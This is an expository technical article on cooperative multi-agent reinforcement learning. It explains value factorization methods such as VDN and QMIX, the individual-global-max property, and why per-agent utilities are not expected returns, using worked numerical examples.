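# Why per-agent utilities in value factorization are not expected returns, and what follows for credit assignment in cooperating teams

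## Background: teams with one reward, returns and value functions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number (the reward), and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act at once and all receive the same number, the shared reward. A well-known testbed uses the video game StarCraft II. In *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) set up battles in which each agent controls one unit and sees only what lies within a fixed radius of it. By default, the agents share one reward for damage dealt, enemies killed and battles won.

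A shared reward measures how well the team did as a whole, but it doesn't show which agents' actions helped. Working that out is the problem of credit assignment. Many methods for such teams use value factorization, which means they learn one value for the team, built from a separate function for each agent. These per-agent functions look a lot like the value functions of single-agent reinforcement learning, but whether they are value functions depends on the technical definition, which is stricter than the everyday meaning of "value".

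### The cooperative task

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of two robots pushing a box. Talking takes time that the robots could spend pushing, so between messages each robot has to decide what to do from its own sensors. They model such problems as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. At each step, the agents may not see the full state of the world, and they choose their actions simultaneously, each using its own information. The actions together determine how likely each next state is, the team receives one reward, and each agent gets its own new observation.

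Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes the model as a tuple, here with slightly different letters:

$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, \mathcal{H}, \gamma \rangle$$

- $I$ is the set of agents, $i = 1, \dots, n$.
- $S$ is the set of states $s$, with a probability distribution over the starting state.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. One action from each agent makes a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$.
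- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the shared reward.
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations that agent $i$ can receive.
- $O(\mathbf{a}, s', \mathbf{o})$ is the probability that the agents receive the observations $\mathbf{o} = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$ after $\mathbf{a}$ has led to $s'$.
- $\mathcal{H}$ is the number of steps until the task ends, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Most work needs only one of the two.

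The task is cooperative because all agents share a single reward function $R$. If each agent had its own reward function, the same model would describe a game in which the agents' interests can conflict.

A single observation may not include everything important, so an agent usually benefits from memory. Agent $i$'s local history $h_i$ is the list of its own past actions and observations, and its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. A joint policy $\pi$ is a set of such policies, one per agent. The reward isn't part of $h_i$. Only the learning algorithm needs it, so a trained team can act where nobody computes a reward.

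These tasks are hard to solve even when their dynamics and rewards are fully known. Suppose an agent has two actions, two possible observations and four steps. It can meet 15 different observation histories (1 + 2 + 4 + 8), which gives it $2^{15}$ = 32,768 deterministic policies, and a team of two such agents has about a billion joint policies. A fifth step raises the count to roughly $4.6 \times 10^{18}$. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the general problem, for two or more agents and a limited number of steps, is complete for the complexity class NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time). No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and in the worst case an exact method most likely needs doubly exponential time. Practical methods instead learn approximate solutions from experience, and most of them learn some kind of value function to do so.

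### Returns and values for a single agent

The definitions are easiest to follow for one agent that sees the whole state. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the return from step $t$ onward is the discounted sum

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}.$$

With rewards of 1, 0 and 8 and a discount factor of 0.9, the return from the first step is $1 + 0 + 0.81 \times 8 = 7.48$.

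A return belongs to one particular run. A value is an average over many possible runs, and some policy $\pi$ has to settle how likely each run is. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning defines two value functions for a given policy, the state value and the action value:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad q_\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a].$$

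The state value is the expected return for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value is the expected return for an agent that first takes action $a$, whether or not $\pi$ would have chosen it, and follows $\pi$ from then on.

Because $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$, the value of a state must agree with the values of the states that can follow it. This is the Bellman equation:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[r + \gamma v_\pi(s')\bigr],$$

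where $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$ with reward $r$. The textbook's example is a grid of five squares by five, on which an agent wanders in the four compass directions at random, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The central square has a value of 0.7. Its neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.4, and a move to any of them earns nothing, so the right-hand side is 0.9 times their average of 0.75, or 0.675, which rounds to 0.7. One special square pays 10 for any move and drops the agent at the bottom edge, on a square worth −1.3. Its value is $10 + 0.9 \times (-1.3)$, about 8.8. That is less than the reward it pays, because a random walker at the edge keeps bumping into the wall and losing a point.

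For a given policy, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, so the values cannot be shifted. If we add 5 to the value of every square in the grid, the left side of each equation rises by 5 but the right side rises by only 4.5, because the discount factor is 0.9. The new numbers are therefore no longer the values of that policy. Raising every value by 5 would require adding 0.5 to each reward.

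A state's value can also be checked more directly by running the policy many times from that state and averaging the returns. The average converges to the value as the number of runs grows. White, Modayil and Sutton (2012), in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, did something close to this on a physical robot. Using sensor readings as rewards, the robot learned 795 value functions at once, one for each combination of 53 sensors, five fixed policies (such as "always rotate clockwise") and three discount factors. It learned them while moving mostly at random in a two-metre pen. About every five seconds on average, it stopped learning and followed one of the five policies for five seconds, and the researchers compared the prediction made at the start with the observed return. Averaged over all the value functions, the squared error ended up smaller than the variance of the returns, so the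 predictions captured part of the variation. The tests took up half of a run of more than seven hours, but they were possible because each function's sensor, policy and discount factor determined which quantity to measure.

Most of the methods for teams descend from Q-learning, a standard way to learn action values by trial and error. The algorithm keeps an estimate $Q(s, a)$ and corrects it after every step:

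$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, is the reward just received plus a discounted estimate of the best future return. The estimates converge to the action values of the best policy if a single agent sees the state, keeps exploring and lowers its learning rate appropriately.

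### The joint action-value

Nothing in these definitions requires the action to come from one agent. Put the joint action in place of $a$ and the joint history $\mathbf{h} = (h_1, \dots, h_n)$ in place of $s$, and the result is the joint action-value, the team's expected return after a given joint action:

$$Q^\pi(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid \mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{h},\, \mathbf{a}_t = \mathbf{a}].$$

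This is a value function in the full sense because it gives the expected return from the shared reward under the joint policy, and observed returns can confirm or refute it.

The running example is a small game that Rashid and colleagues also use. Two agents each choose A or B simultaneously, the team receives the payoff, and the game ends.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 0 | 1 |
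| **Agent 1 plays B** | 1 | 8 |

The game has only one step, so the return is the payoff and the joint action-values are the four numbers in the table: $Q(A,A) = 0$, $Q(A,B) = Q(B,A) = 1$ and $Q(B,B) = 8$. The value of the game still depends on the policy. It is $(0 + 1 + 1 + 8)/4 = 2.5$ if both agents flip fair coins, and 8 if both always play B.

Four numbers are easy to learn, but each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions by the number of actions it has. Five agents with ten actions each have $10^5$ = 100,000 joint actions, and a sixth makes it a million. Q-learning on joint actions would need an estimate for each of them at every joint history, and would have to find the largest at every update. The largest army in the StarCraft testbed has 27 soldiers facing 30 enemies. Each soldier has up to 36 actions (four moves, stopping, doing nothing, and one attack per enemy), so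 there are up to about $10^{42}$ joint actions. Separate lists for each agent grow far more slowly, and five agents with ten actions each need only 50 numbers.

Besides size, each agent's limited information is an obstacle. Even with a perfect joint action-value function, an agent would need the joint history $\mathbf{h}$ to find the best entry, and during the task it has only its own part, $h_i$. Rashid and colleagues point out that a joint function offers no obvious way for each agent to choose its own action from its own observations.

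### Training together, acting apart

The usual response is to treat learning and acting as separate phases. Training mostly takes place in a simulator, where the algorithm can read the full state and every agent's history and actions. Afterwards, each agent acts on $h_i$ alone. This is centralised training with decentralised execution, which according to Amato is by far the most popular approach to cooperative learning. The idea is older than reinforcement learning, since team decision theorists in the 1950s already planned for the whole team and then gave each member a part of the plan. Amato knows of no formal definition of the term, and he uses it broadly for any learning that relies on information or coordination the agents will lack when they act.

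The simplest alternative does without the central phase. In independent Q-learning, which dates from 1993, each agent runs ordinary Q-learning on its own history and its own actions and treats its teammates as part of the environment. One round for agent $i$ goes as follows. It looks up $Q_i(h_i, \cdot)$ and usually takes the action with the highest number, with an occasional random choice for exploration. It then receives the shared reward $r$ and its own observation $o_i$, which it appends together with $a_i$ to its history to form $h_i'$. Finally it applies the Q-learning update, written here as a weighted average of the old estimate and the target, where $b$ stands for any action open to the agent at the next step:

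$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(h_i,a_i) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(h_i',b)\bigr].$$

The teammates' actions do not appear in this formula, but they affect it through the data, because they helped to produce both $r$ and $o_i$. *Exploration with Unreliable Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines each agent's function in this method as the expected return given that agent's own history and action, and adds that this return also depends on how the other agents behave.

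In the two-agent game the dependence is easy to write down. If agent 2 plays B with probability $p$, agent 1's two numbers head for

$$Q_1(A) = p, \qquad Q_1(B) = (1 - p) \cdot 1 + p \cdot 8 = 1 + 7p.$$

| How agent 2 behaves | $p$ | $Q_1(A)$ | $Q_1(B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flips a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Prefers B, but chooses at random one time in ten | 0.95 | 0.95 | 7.65 |
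| Always plays B | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Agent 1's action B is worth 1, 4.5, 7.65 or 8 depending on $p$, although the rules of the game never change. Agent 2 is learning too, so $p$ drifts while agent 1 is still estimating the consequences of its actions. This is called non-stationarity, and it removes the convergence guarantee that Q-learning has for a single agent. The problem gets worse when agents store old experience and learn from it later, as most modern versions of Q-learning do. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes such a memory as constantly confusing the agent with obsolete experience. In this game, if agent 1 learned from records of the period when agent 2 chose by coin flip, it would still estimate B at 4.5 long after its true value had risen to 7.65.

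The error does no harm in this game because B is better than A for every $p$, but it can do harm with other payoffs. If the 0 in the table were a 2, A would be agent 1's better choice whenever agent 2 plays B less than one time in eight. Amato notes that even accurate values may not be enough when there are several best joint actions. If both (A,A) and (B,B) paid 8 and a mismatch paid 1, two agents that each chose A or B with equal probability would correctly learn a value of 4.5 for both actions, which would not help them settle on the same one. Independent Q-learning still often works well in practice, and Rashid and colleagues call it a surprisingly strong baseline.

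It also gives its numbers a plain meaning. $Q_1(B) = 4.5$ estimates the team's return when agent 1 plays B and agent 2 flips a coin, and anyone can test the estimate by letting them play. In value factorization, each agent likewise has one number per action and takes the action with the largest. But training compares only the combination of all the agents' numbers with the team's return, never one agent's number by itself. This leaves open what each agent's number measures.

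## How per-agent utilities are trained from a shared reward

The idea of building a team's value out of smaller functions predates deep learning. *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and Parr, 2001) gave each agent $j$ a function $Q_j$, described as its "local contribution to the total utility function". The team aims to maximise the sum of these functions. Today's per-agent utilities get their name from this line of work, but they differ from the original local functions in two ways that affect what their values mean.

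### Local functions on a coordination graph

In the 2001 model, an agent's local function can depend on a few other agents' actions as well as its own. A coordination graph keeps track of this, with a node for each agent and an edge between any two that have to choose together. The paper's example has four agents:

$$Q = Q_1(a_1,a_2) + Q_2(a_2,a_4) + Q_3(a_1,a_3) + Q_4(a_3,a_4).$$

The agents can find the best joint action without trying them all. Agent 4's action appears only in $Q_2$ and $Q_4$, so agent 4 works out its best reply to every combination of $a_2$ and $a_3$ and records what that reply is worth:

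$$e_4(a_2,a_3) = \max_{a_4}\,\bigl[Q_2(a_2,a_4) + Q_4(a_3,a_4)\bigr].$$

The new function $e_4$ replaces $Q_2$ and $Q_4$, leaving a problem with three agents. Eliminating agent 3 and then agent 2 in the same way leaves only agent 1, which picks its best action. The other agents then choose their actions in reverse order of elimination, each based on the choices already made. With ten actions per agent, a full search would evaluate 10,000 joint actions, while this procedure evaluates 2,110 combinations (1,000 + 1,000 + 100 + 10). This reduction depends on a sparse graph, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents that one elimination step has to consider together.

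Guestrin and colleagues assume that the reward arrives already divided. The team's reward is a sum of local rewards $r_j$, each depending on a small part of the system, and the local functions are

$$Q_j = r_j + g_j,$$

where $g_j$ is the expected value, one step later, of a local function $h_j$ of the state. The immediate part of each $Q_j$ is therefore a quantity that the designer specified and could measure separately. The future part is looser. A linear program chooses weights for the functions $h_j$ so that their weighted sum approximates the team's long-run value, and it places no such demand on any single $h_j$.

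*Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr, 2002) extends the approach from planning to learning, with agents that coordinate their parameter updates as well as their actions. *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation* (Kok and Vlassis, 2006) also splits the team's payoff into local terms on a coordination graph. Rashid and colleagues point out that these methods need a graph supplied in advance and require agents to exchange messages while they act.

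Deleting every edge removes both requirements. Each $Q_i$ then depends only on agent $i$'s action, so each agent can maximise its own function without communicating with the others. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) identifies this special case as the value decomposition network, which started the current family of methods.

### Value decomposition networks

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, dropped the local rewards as well as the edges. In their method, VDN for short, the learning algorithm receives only the shared reward and models the joint action-value as a plain sum:

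$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i,a_i).$$

A special case motivates the sum of per-agent utilities. Suppose the team's reward is $r_1(o_1,a_1) + r_2(o_2,a_2)$. The expected return then splits exactly into one expected return per agent, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. But each agent's expected return can depend on the full state and on both agents' actions, since one agent's action may change what the other encounters later. A function of agent $i$'s history $h_i$ and action $a_i$ alone can then only approximate that return. The algorithm also never receives $r_1$ and $r_2$ separately, even in tasks where they exist.

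Amato sets out a simple version of the training loop:

1. Each agent runs a neural network with memory, which takes in the newest observation and outputs one number per available action. The agent chooses from these numbers as in independent Q-learning. The algorithm stores the agents' actions and observations with the shared reward.
2. The algorithm draws a stored episode and feeds each agent's own history through that agent's network. From the output it keeps the number for the action that the agent actually took.
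3. It adds these numbers to get $Q_{tot}$.
4. It computes a target from the shared reward and from older copies of the networks, marked with a minus sign, which it refreshes only now and then so that the target doesn't move at every update:

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{b}\, Q_i^{-}(h_i',b).$$

5. It adjusts all the networks to reduce the squared error $(y - Q_{tot})^2$.

Suppose the team receives a reward of 2, the discount factor is 0.9, and the two agents' highest utilities at the next step are 3 and 1. The target is $2 + 0.9 \times (3+1) = 5.6$. If the agents' current utilities for the actions they took are 2.5 and 2, then $Q_{tot}$ is 4.5 and the error is 1.1. After training, each agent uses its own network to choose the action with the highest utility, without computing the sum.

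### Why separate choices can find the joint maximum

The target in step 4 should contain the largest $Q_{tot}$ over all joint actions at the next step, but the formula maximises each agent's utility separately. For a sum, the two are equal. Let $\bar a_i$ be agent $i$'s best action under its own utility. For any joint action $\mathbf{a}$,

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i) \;\le\; \sum_i Q_i(h_i,\bar a_i) = Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\bar{\mathbf{a}}),$$

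because no term on the left can exceed the matching term on the right. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) gives the proof in this form.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named the general property individual-global-max, or IGM. Utilities satisfy it at a joint history $\mathbf{h}$ if

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \Bigl(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1,a_1),\,\dots,\,\arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Bigr).$$

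IGM lets the agents choose their actions separately and still select the joint action that $Q_{tot}$ ranks highest. It also reduces the computation needed for training, because the maximum can be found by searching each agent's own short list of actions instead of every joint action. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) treats this reduction as the main purpose of IGM, and notes that it applies equally to a single agent whose action has many parts.

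IGM is a weak constraint on the utilities, though, because it concerns only which action has the highest utility for each agent. Son and colleagues note that it still holds if we multiply an agent's utilities by any positive constant or add any constant to them. In the two-agent game with payoffs 0, 1, 1 and 8, the best joint action is (B,B), so any utilities that give B a higher value than A for both agents satisfy IGM for the true payoffs. For example, agent 1's utilities could be 0 for A and 1 for B, while agent 2's are −100 and 3.

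IGM also ties the utilities to $Q_{tot}$, which is a learned approximation. If $Q_{tot}$ ranks the wrong joint action highest, agents that each take their highest-utility action will choose it.

### QMIX: a learned mixer in place of the sum

Rashid and colleagues start from the observation that IGM doesn't require a sum. It is enough that $Q_{tot}$ never falls when one agent's utility rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

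To see why, suppose the team starts from any joint action and agent 1 switches to its own best action. Its utility does not fall, so $Q_{tot}$ does not fall. The same holds as each of the other agents switches in turn. Once every agent is taking its own best action, $Q_{tot}$ is at least as high as at the start. This is true for any starting point, so no joint action has a higher $Q_{tot}$ than this one. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026), which applies monotonic mixing to teams of language models, relies on the same agent-by-agent argument.

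The condition allows a slope of zero, so $Q_{tot}$ might not depend on $Q_2$ at all. All of agent 2's actions would then tie under $Q_{tot}$ even if $Q_2$ had a single best action, and the two sides of the IGM equation would differ. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by requiring only that every combination of individually best actions be among the best joint actions, which is what the agent-by-agent argument proves. The reverse implication fails because some value functions satisfy IGM although no monotonic mixer can represent them (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026).

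The resulting method, QMIX, has three kinds of network. The agent networks do the same job as in VDN. In the StarCraft experiments, each has a memory of 64 numbers and takes the agent's current observation and last action as input. All agents share one set of weights to speed up learning, and the input also includes an identity number so that agents can behave differently.

The mixer is a small network with one hidden layer of 32 units. It takes the utilities of the chosen actions and outputs

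$$Q_{tot} = \sum_{k} v_k(s)\,\varphi\Bigl(\sum_i w_{ik}(s)\,Q_i(h_i,a_i) + b_k(s)\Bigr) + c(s), \qquad w_{ik}(s),\,v_k(s) \ge 0.$$

The function $\varphi$ is the exponential linear unit, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns a negative input $x$ into $e^x - 1$. It is increasing, so with non-negative weights the whole expression never falls when a utility rises. The biases $b_k$ and $c$ can have either sign, because adding a constant doesn't change this property. Rashid and colleagues avoided the more common rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for every negative input. With that function, no gradient would reach the agents if all the hidden units had negative inputs.

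The mixer's weights come from hypernetworks, networks that output the weights of another network. Each hypernetwork takes the full state $s$ and produces the weights for one layer of the mixer, using an absolute value to keep them non-negative. Feeding the state directly into the mixer would be simpler, but $Q_{tot}$ could then never fall as a state input rose. For example, more health for an enemy unit could never lower the team's predicted return. With hypernetworks, the state can raise or lower $Q_{tot}$, and the monotonicity constraint applies only to the utilities.

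The two-agent game shows what this adds. One hidden unit is enough. Let both agents have utilities of 0 for A and 7 for B, and let the mixer be

$$Q_{tot} = \varphi(Q_1 + Q_2 - 7) + 1.$$

If both agents play B, the hidden unit outputs 7 and $Q_{tot}$ is 8. If only one does, the unit outputs 0 and $Q_{tot}$ is 1. If neither does, $Q_{tot}$ is $e^{-7}$, about 0.001. These values match the payoff table almost exactly, which no plain sum of utilities can do.

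QMIX trains all of its networks together on one loss, summed over a batch of recorded steps:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{batch}} \bigl(y - Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a},s)\bigr)^2, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}^{-}(\mathbf{h}',\mathbf{a}',s').$$

Because of IGM, the maximum can be computed in one pass through the mixer, using each agent's best next action. In the StarCraft experiments, the algorithm took one gradient step after every episode, on 32 episodes drawn from the latest 5,000, and updated the older copies of the networks every 200 episodes. The agents chose all their actions at random at first, and the share of random actions fell to one in twenty over the first 50,000 steps. The mixer and hypernetworks are needed only during training, so a trained team can act with the agent networks alone.

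### The error that reaches one agent

What does agent $i$'s network learn from a loss that never mentions agent $i$? Write the joint error as $\delta = y - Q_{tot}$ and use half the squared error, $\tfrac12\delta^2$, so that no factor of 2 appears. The algorithm treats the target $y$ as a fixed number. By the chain rule, the downhill direction for agent $i$'s utility is

$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial Q_i}\,\tfrac12\,\delta^2 = \delta \cdot \frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}.$$

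To update the weights of agent $i$'s network, the training algorithm multiplies the team's error by the mixer's slope with respect to $Q_i$, then by the derivative of $Q_i$ with respect to those weights. The shared reward affects the network only through the product of the error and the slope.

In VDN the slope is 1 for every agent, so they all receive the same error. *Distributed Value Decomposition Networks with Networked Agents* (2025) uses this to avoid needing a central trainer. The agents exchange messages to estimate the joint error, then use that estimate to update their own networks.

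In QMIX the slope can differ between agents. If $z_k$ is the input to hidden unit $k$, differentiating the mixer gives

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} = \sum_k w_{ik}(s)\,\varphi'(z_k)\,v_k(s).$$

*ReMIX* (2023) derives a similar formula but puts $\varphi'$ in front of the sum, which is correct only if $\varphi'$ has the same value at every hidden unit. An agent with larger weights gets a stronger signal, and the strength also depends on the current utilities. In the one-unit mixer above, both slopes are 1 as long as at least one agent plays B. At (A,A) they drop to $e^{-7}$, so less than a thousandth of any error reaches each agent's utility.

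The sign of the update, however, is the same for the whole team. No slope is negative, so a negative error can never raise the utility of any action just taken, even if that action was sensible. Suppose agent 1 plays B and agent 2 plays A when $Q_{tot}$ for that pair is 4. The reward is 1, so the error is −3. If $Q_{tot}$ is the sum of the utilities, agent 1's utility for B falls by as much as agent 2's utility for A, although B was the right choice for agent 1.

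In the two-agent game, VDN starts with all utilities at 0 and a step size of 0.1. Both agents play B and the reward is 8. The game ends there, so the target is also 8. $Q_{tot}$ is 0, so the error is 8, and the slope of $Q_{tot}$ with respect to each agent's utility is 1. Each agent's utility for B therefore rises by $0.1 \times 8 = 0.8$, and $Q_{tot}(B,B)$ becomes 1.6. $Q_{tot}(A,B)$ also rises, from 0 to 0.8, because it includes agent 2's utility for B, even though the agents have not tried that pair.

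Independent Q-learning would have made the same first step, since each agent would have moved a tenth of the way from 0 to 8. The methods part at the second. If the agents keep playing (B,B), the numbers develop as follows:

| Updates on (B,B) | Independent Q-learning: each $Q_i(B)$ | VDN: each $Q_i(B)$ | VDN: $Q_{tot}(B,B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 1.44 | 2.88 |
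| 3 | 2.17 | 1.95 | 3.90 |
| In the limit | 8 | 4 | 8 |

If the shared reward is 8, an independent learner adjusts its own estimate until it reaches 8, while VDN adjusts the two agents' utilities until their sum is 8.

Every agent gets the same error, so the utilities can diverge only through differences in which actions the agents took when the errors occurred. If the second joint action had been (A,B) instead, with a reward of 1, the error would have been 0.2. Agent 2's utility for B would have risen to 0.82, while agent 1's stayed at 0.80. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes VDN as assigning credit according to how well an agent's state and action predict the team's return, which is a weaker standard than whether they caused it. If agent 2 had a button that did nothing, and happened to press it every time agent 1 did something useful, the updates would raise both agents'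 utilities for those actions equally.

Training never supplies a target for any single $Q_i$. In the earlier example, the target was 5.6 for the two agents together, and neither the reward nor the loss determines how much of it belongs to agent 1. Sunehag and colleagues describe the utilities as "learned implicitly" and do not require them to be action-values for any particular reward. Rashid and colleagues note that each $Q_i$ is, strictly speaking, a utility function, though they call it a value function for simplicity.

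The table's limit of 4 for each agent depends on the starting values. If agent 1's utility for B had started at 5 and agent 2's at 0, the first error would have been 3, and the same equal updates would have taken the utilities to 6.5 and 1.5. These also add up to 8, so the error would be zero and learning would stop.

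## Why a per-agent utility is not an expected return

When VDN trains on (B,B) alone, the agents' utilities for B end at 4 and 4 from one starting point and at 6.5 and 1.5 from another. An expected return can't depend on the learner's initial values. The team also earned 8 every time, so the expected return is 8, and none of the four utilities equals it.

Researchers who work on these methods know this, but they rarely spend more than a sentence on it. Rashid and colleagues call each $Q_i$ a value function for simplicity, but note that "by itself" it does not estimate an expected return. Sun, Lee and Lee (2021) explain in *DFAC Framework* that this is because no agent has a reward of its own. Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the strongest statement, in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They write that an agent's utilities "merely"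 order its actions, and that even well-trained utilities should not be expected to approximate the agent's action values under either its current policy or the best one.

All three papers state the point as background without proving it. The proof is short, and it also shows that calling a utility "merely an ordering" is not quite right, because summed utilities contain somewhat more than an ordering and utilities under the most flexible mixers contain less.

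### One reward, one Bellman equation

A value function has to satisfy a Bellman equation, and a Bellman equation needs a reward. The team has one of each:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}',\mathbf{a}')\bigr].$$

To write the same equation for $Q_i$ we would need a reward $r_i$, and the task doesn't provide one. If we use the shared reward instead, we get what independent Q-learning estimates, the team's expected return after agent $i$'s action. This is an expected return, but VDN's utilities can't all equal it because VDN adds them up. If both agents in the two-agent game choose between A and B by flipping a coin, an independent learner values A at 0.5 and B at 4.5. The sum of two such values averages 5 over the four joint actions, while the payoffs average 2.5. With $n$ agents, the sum would be $n$ times too large on average.

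So the utilities have to divide the team's value among the agents. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the training problem for a one-step game in which two agents each decide whether to repair a component. In this game, VDN minimises the squared error between $Q_1 + Q_2$ and the reward over all joint actions.

Counting unknowns shows how much this leaves open. Our game has four utilities, $Q_1(A)$, $Q_1(B)$, $Q_2(A)$ and $Q_2(B)$, and four joint actions. But the entries of an additive table always satisfy

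$$Q_{tot}(A,A) + Q_{tot}(B,B) = Q_{tot}(A,B) + Q_{tot}(B,A),$$

so any three of them determine the fourth. Three independent numbers can't pin down four utilities. With $n$ agents and $m$ actions each, there are $nm$ utilities and only $nm - (n-1)$ independent sums, which leaves $n-1$ numbers free. For a team of 27 that means 26 free numbers in every state that all of the agents can recognise.

### Offsets and rescaling

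In VDN, $Q_{tot}$ is the sum of the utilities $Q_i$. If we add a constant $c_i$ to each $Q_i$, and the constants $c_1, \dots, c_n$ sum to zero, $Q_{tot}$ stays the same for every joint action. Each agent's best action also stays the same, because the utilities of all its actions shift by the same amount. The training target depends on the utilities only through the maximum of $Q_{tot}$, so the error doesn't change either, and every agent receives that error with a slope of 1. A learner that keeps its utilities in a table therefore makes the same updates with or without the offset, and the offset remains however much data it trains on.

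Offsets can vary with anything that all the agents observe, such as the time step, or the full state if everyone sees it. If agent 1's offset depended on something only agent 1 could see, the other agents' offsets couldn't cancel it, and $Q_{tot}$ would change.

Each utility is the sum of a level and an advantage. The level $V_i(h_i)$ is the highest utility available after the history $h_i$. The advantage $A_i(h_i,a_i)$ is the action's utility minus that level, so it is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2023) restates IGM using only advantages, because the level doesn't affect which action is best. In a real value function, the level would be the most informative part, since it is the return the agent can expect if it acts well.

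A monotonic mixer allows much more than offsets. We can put an agent's utilities through any strictly increasing function, as long as the mixer undoes it before combining them. In the one-unit mixer that nearly reproduced the payoff table, both agents had utilities of 0 for A and 7 for B. Multiply agent 1's utilities by 10 and add 3, which makes them 3 and 73, and change the mixer to

$$Q_{tot} = \varphi(0.1\,Q_1 + Q_2 - 7.3) + 1.$$

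$Q_{tot}$ is unchanged, the mixer is still monotonic, and the agents make the same choices. But agent 1 now has a utility of 73 in a game whose payoff never exceeds 8. Unlike an offset under VDN, this change affects later training, because the mixer's slope with respect to agent 1's utility is now a tenth of what it was.

If the mixer can represent every function that satisfies IGM, hardly anything about the utilities is fixed. Baisero and colleagues show that all such functions, and no others, can take the form

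$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = w(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \sum_i A_i(h_i,a_i) + b(\mathbf{h}), \qquad w(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) > 0,$$

with $w$ and $b$ otherwise free. The levels have dropped out completely, and $b$ does their work. In our game, let both agents have an advantage of 0 for B and −1 for A. Setting $b = 8$, with $w = 7$ for the mixed pairs and $w = 4$ for (A,A), reproduces the payoffs exactly. If agent 1's advantage for A were −100, we could still reproduce them, with $w = 0.07$ for (A,B) and about 0.08 for (A,A). With a third action, even the order of the two worse ones would be arbitrary, since $w$ could make up for either order. QPLEX, an earlier method with the same range, has the rescaling built into its network, which multiplies each agent's utilities by positive weights and adds biases to them before summing.

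The mixer determines what we can learn from an agent's utilities. In the most flexible case, we can identify only the agent's best action. If the mixer is a plain sum, the utilities are fixed up to an added constant, so the differences between them are also meaningful.

### What training on a sum produces

*Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) derives a formula for the utilities when the factorization is a sum, using an idealised version of VDN that works from a fixed set of recorded steps. In each round, the algorithm freezes the targets, then finds the utilities that minimise the squared error over all the records at once. In the formula, $y(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the expected target after joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$, and all averages are over the behaviour data.

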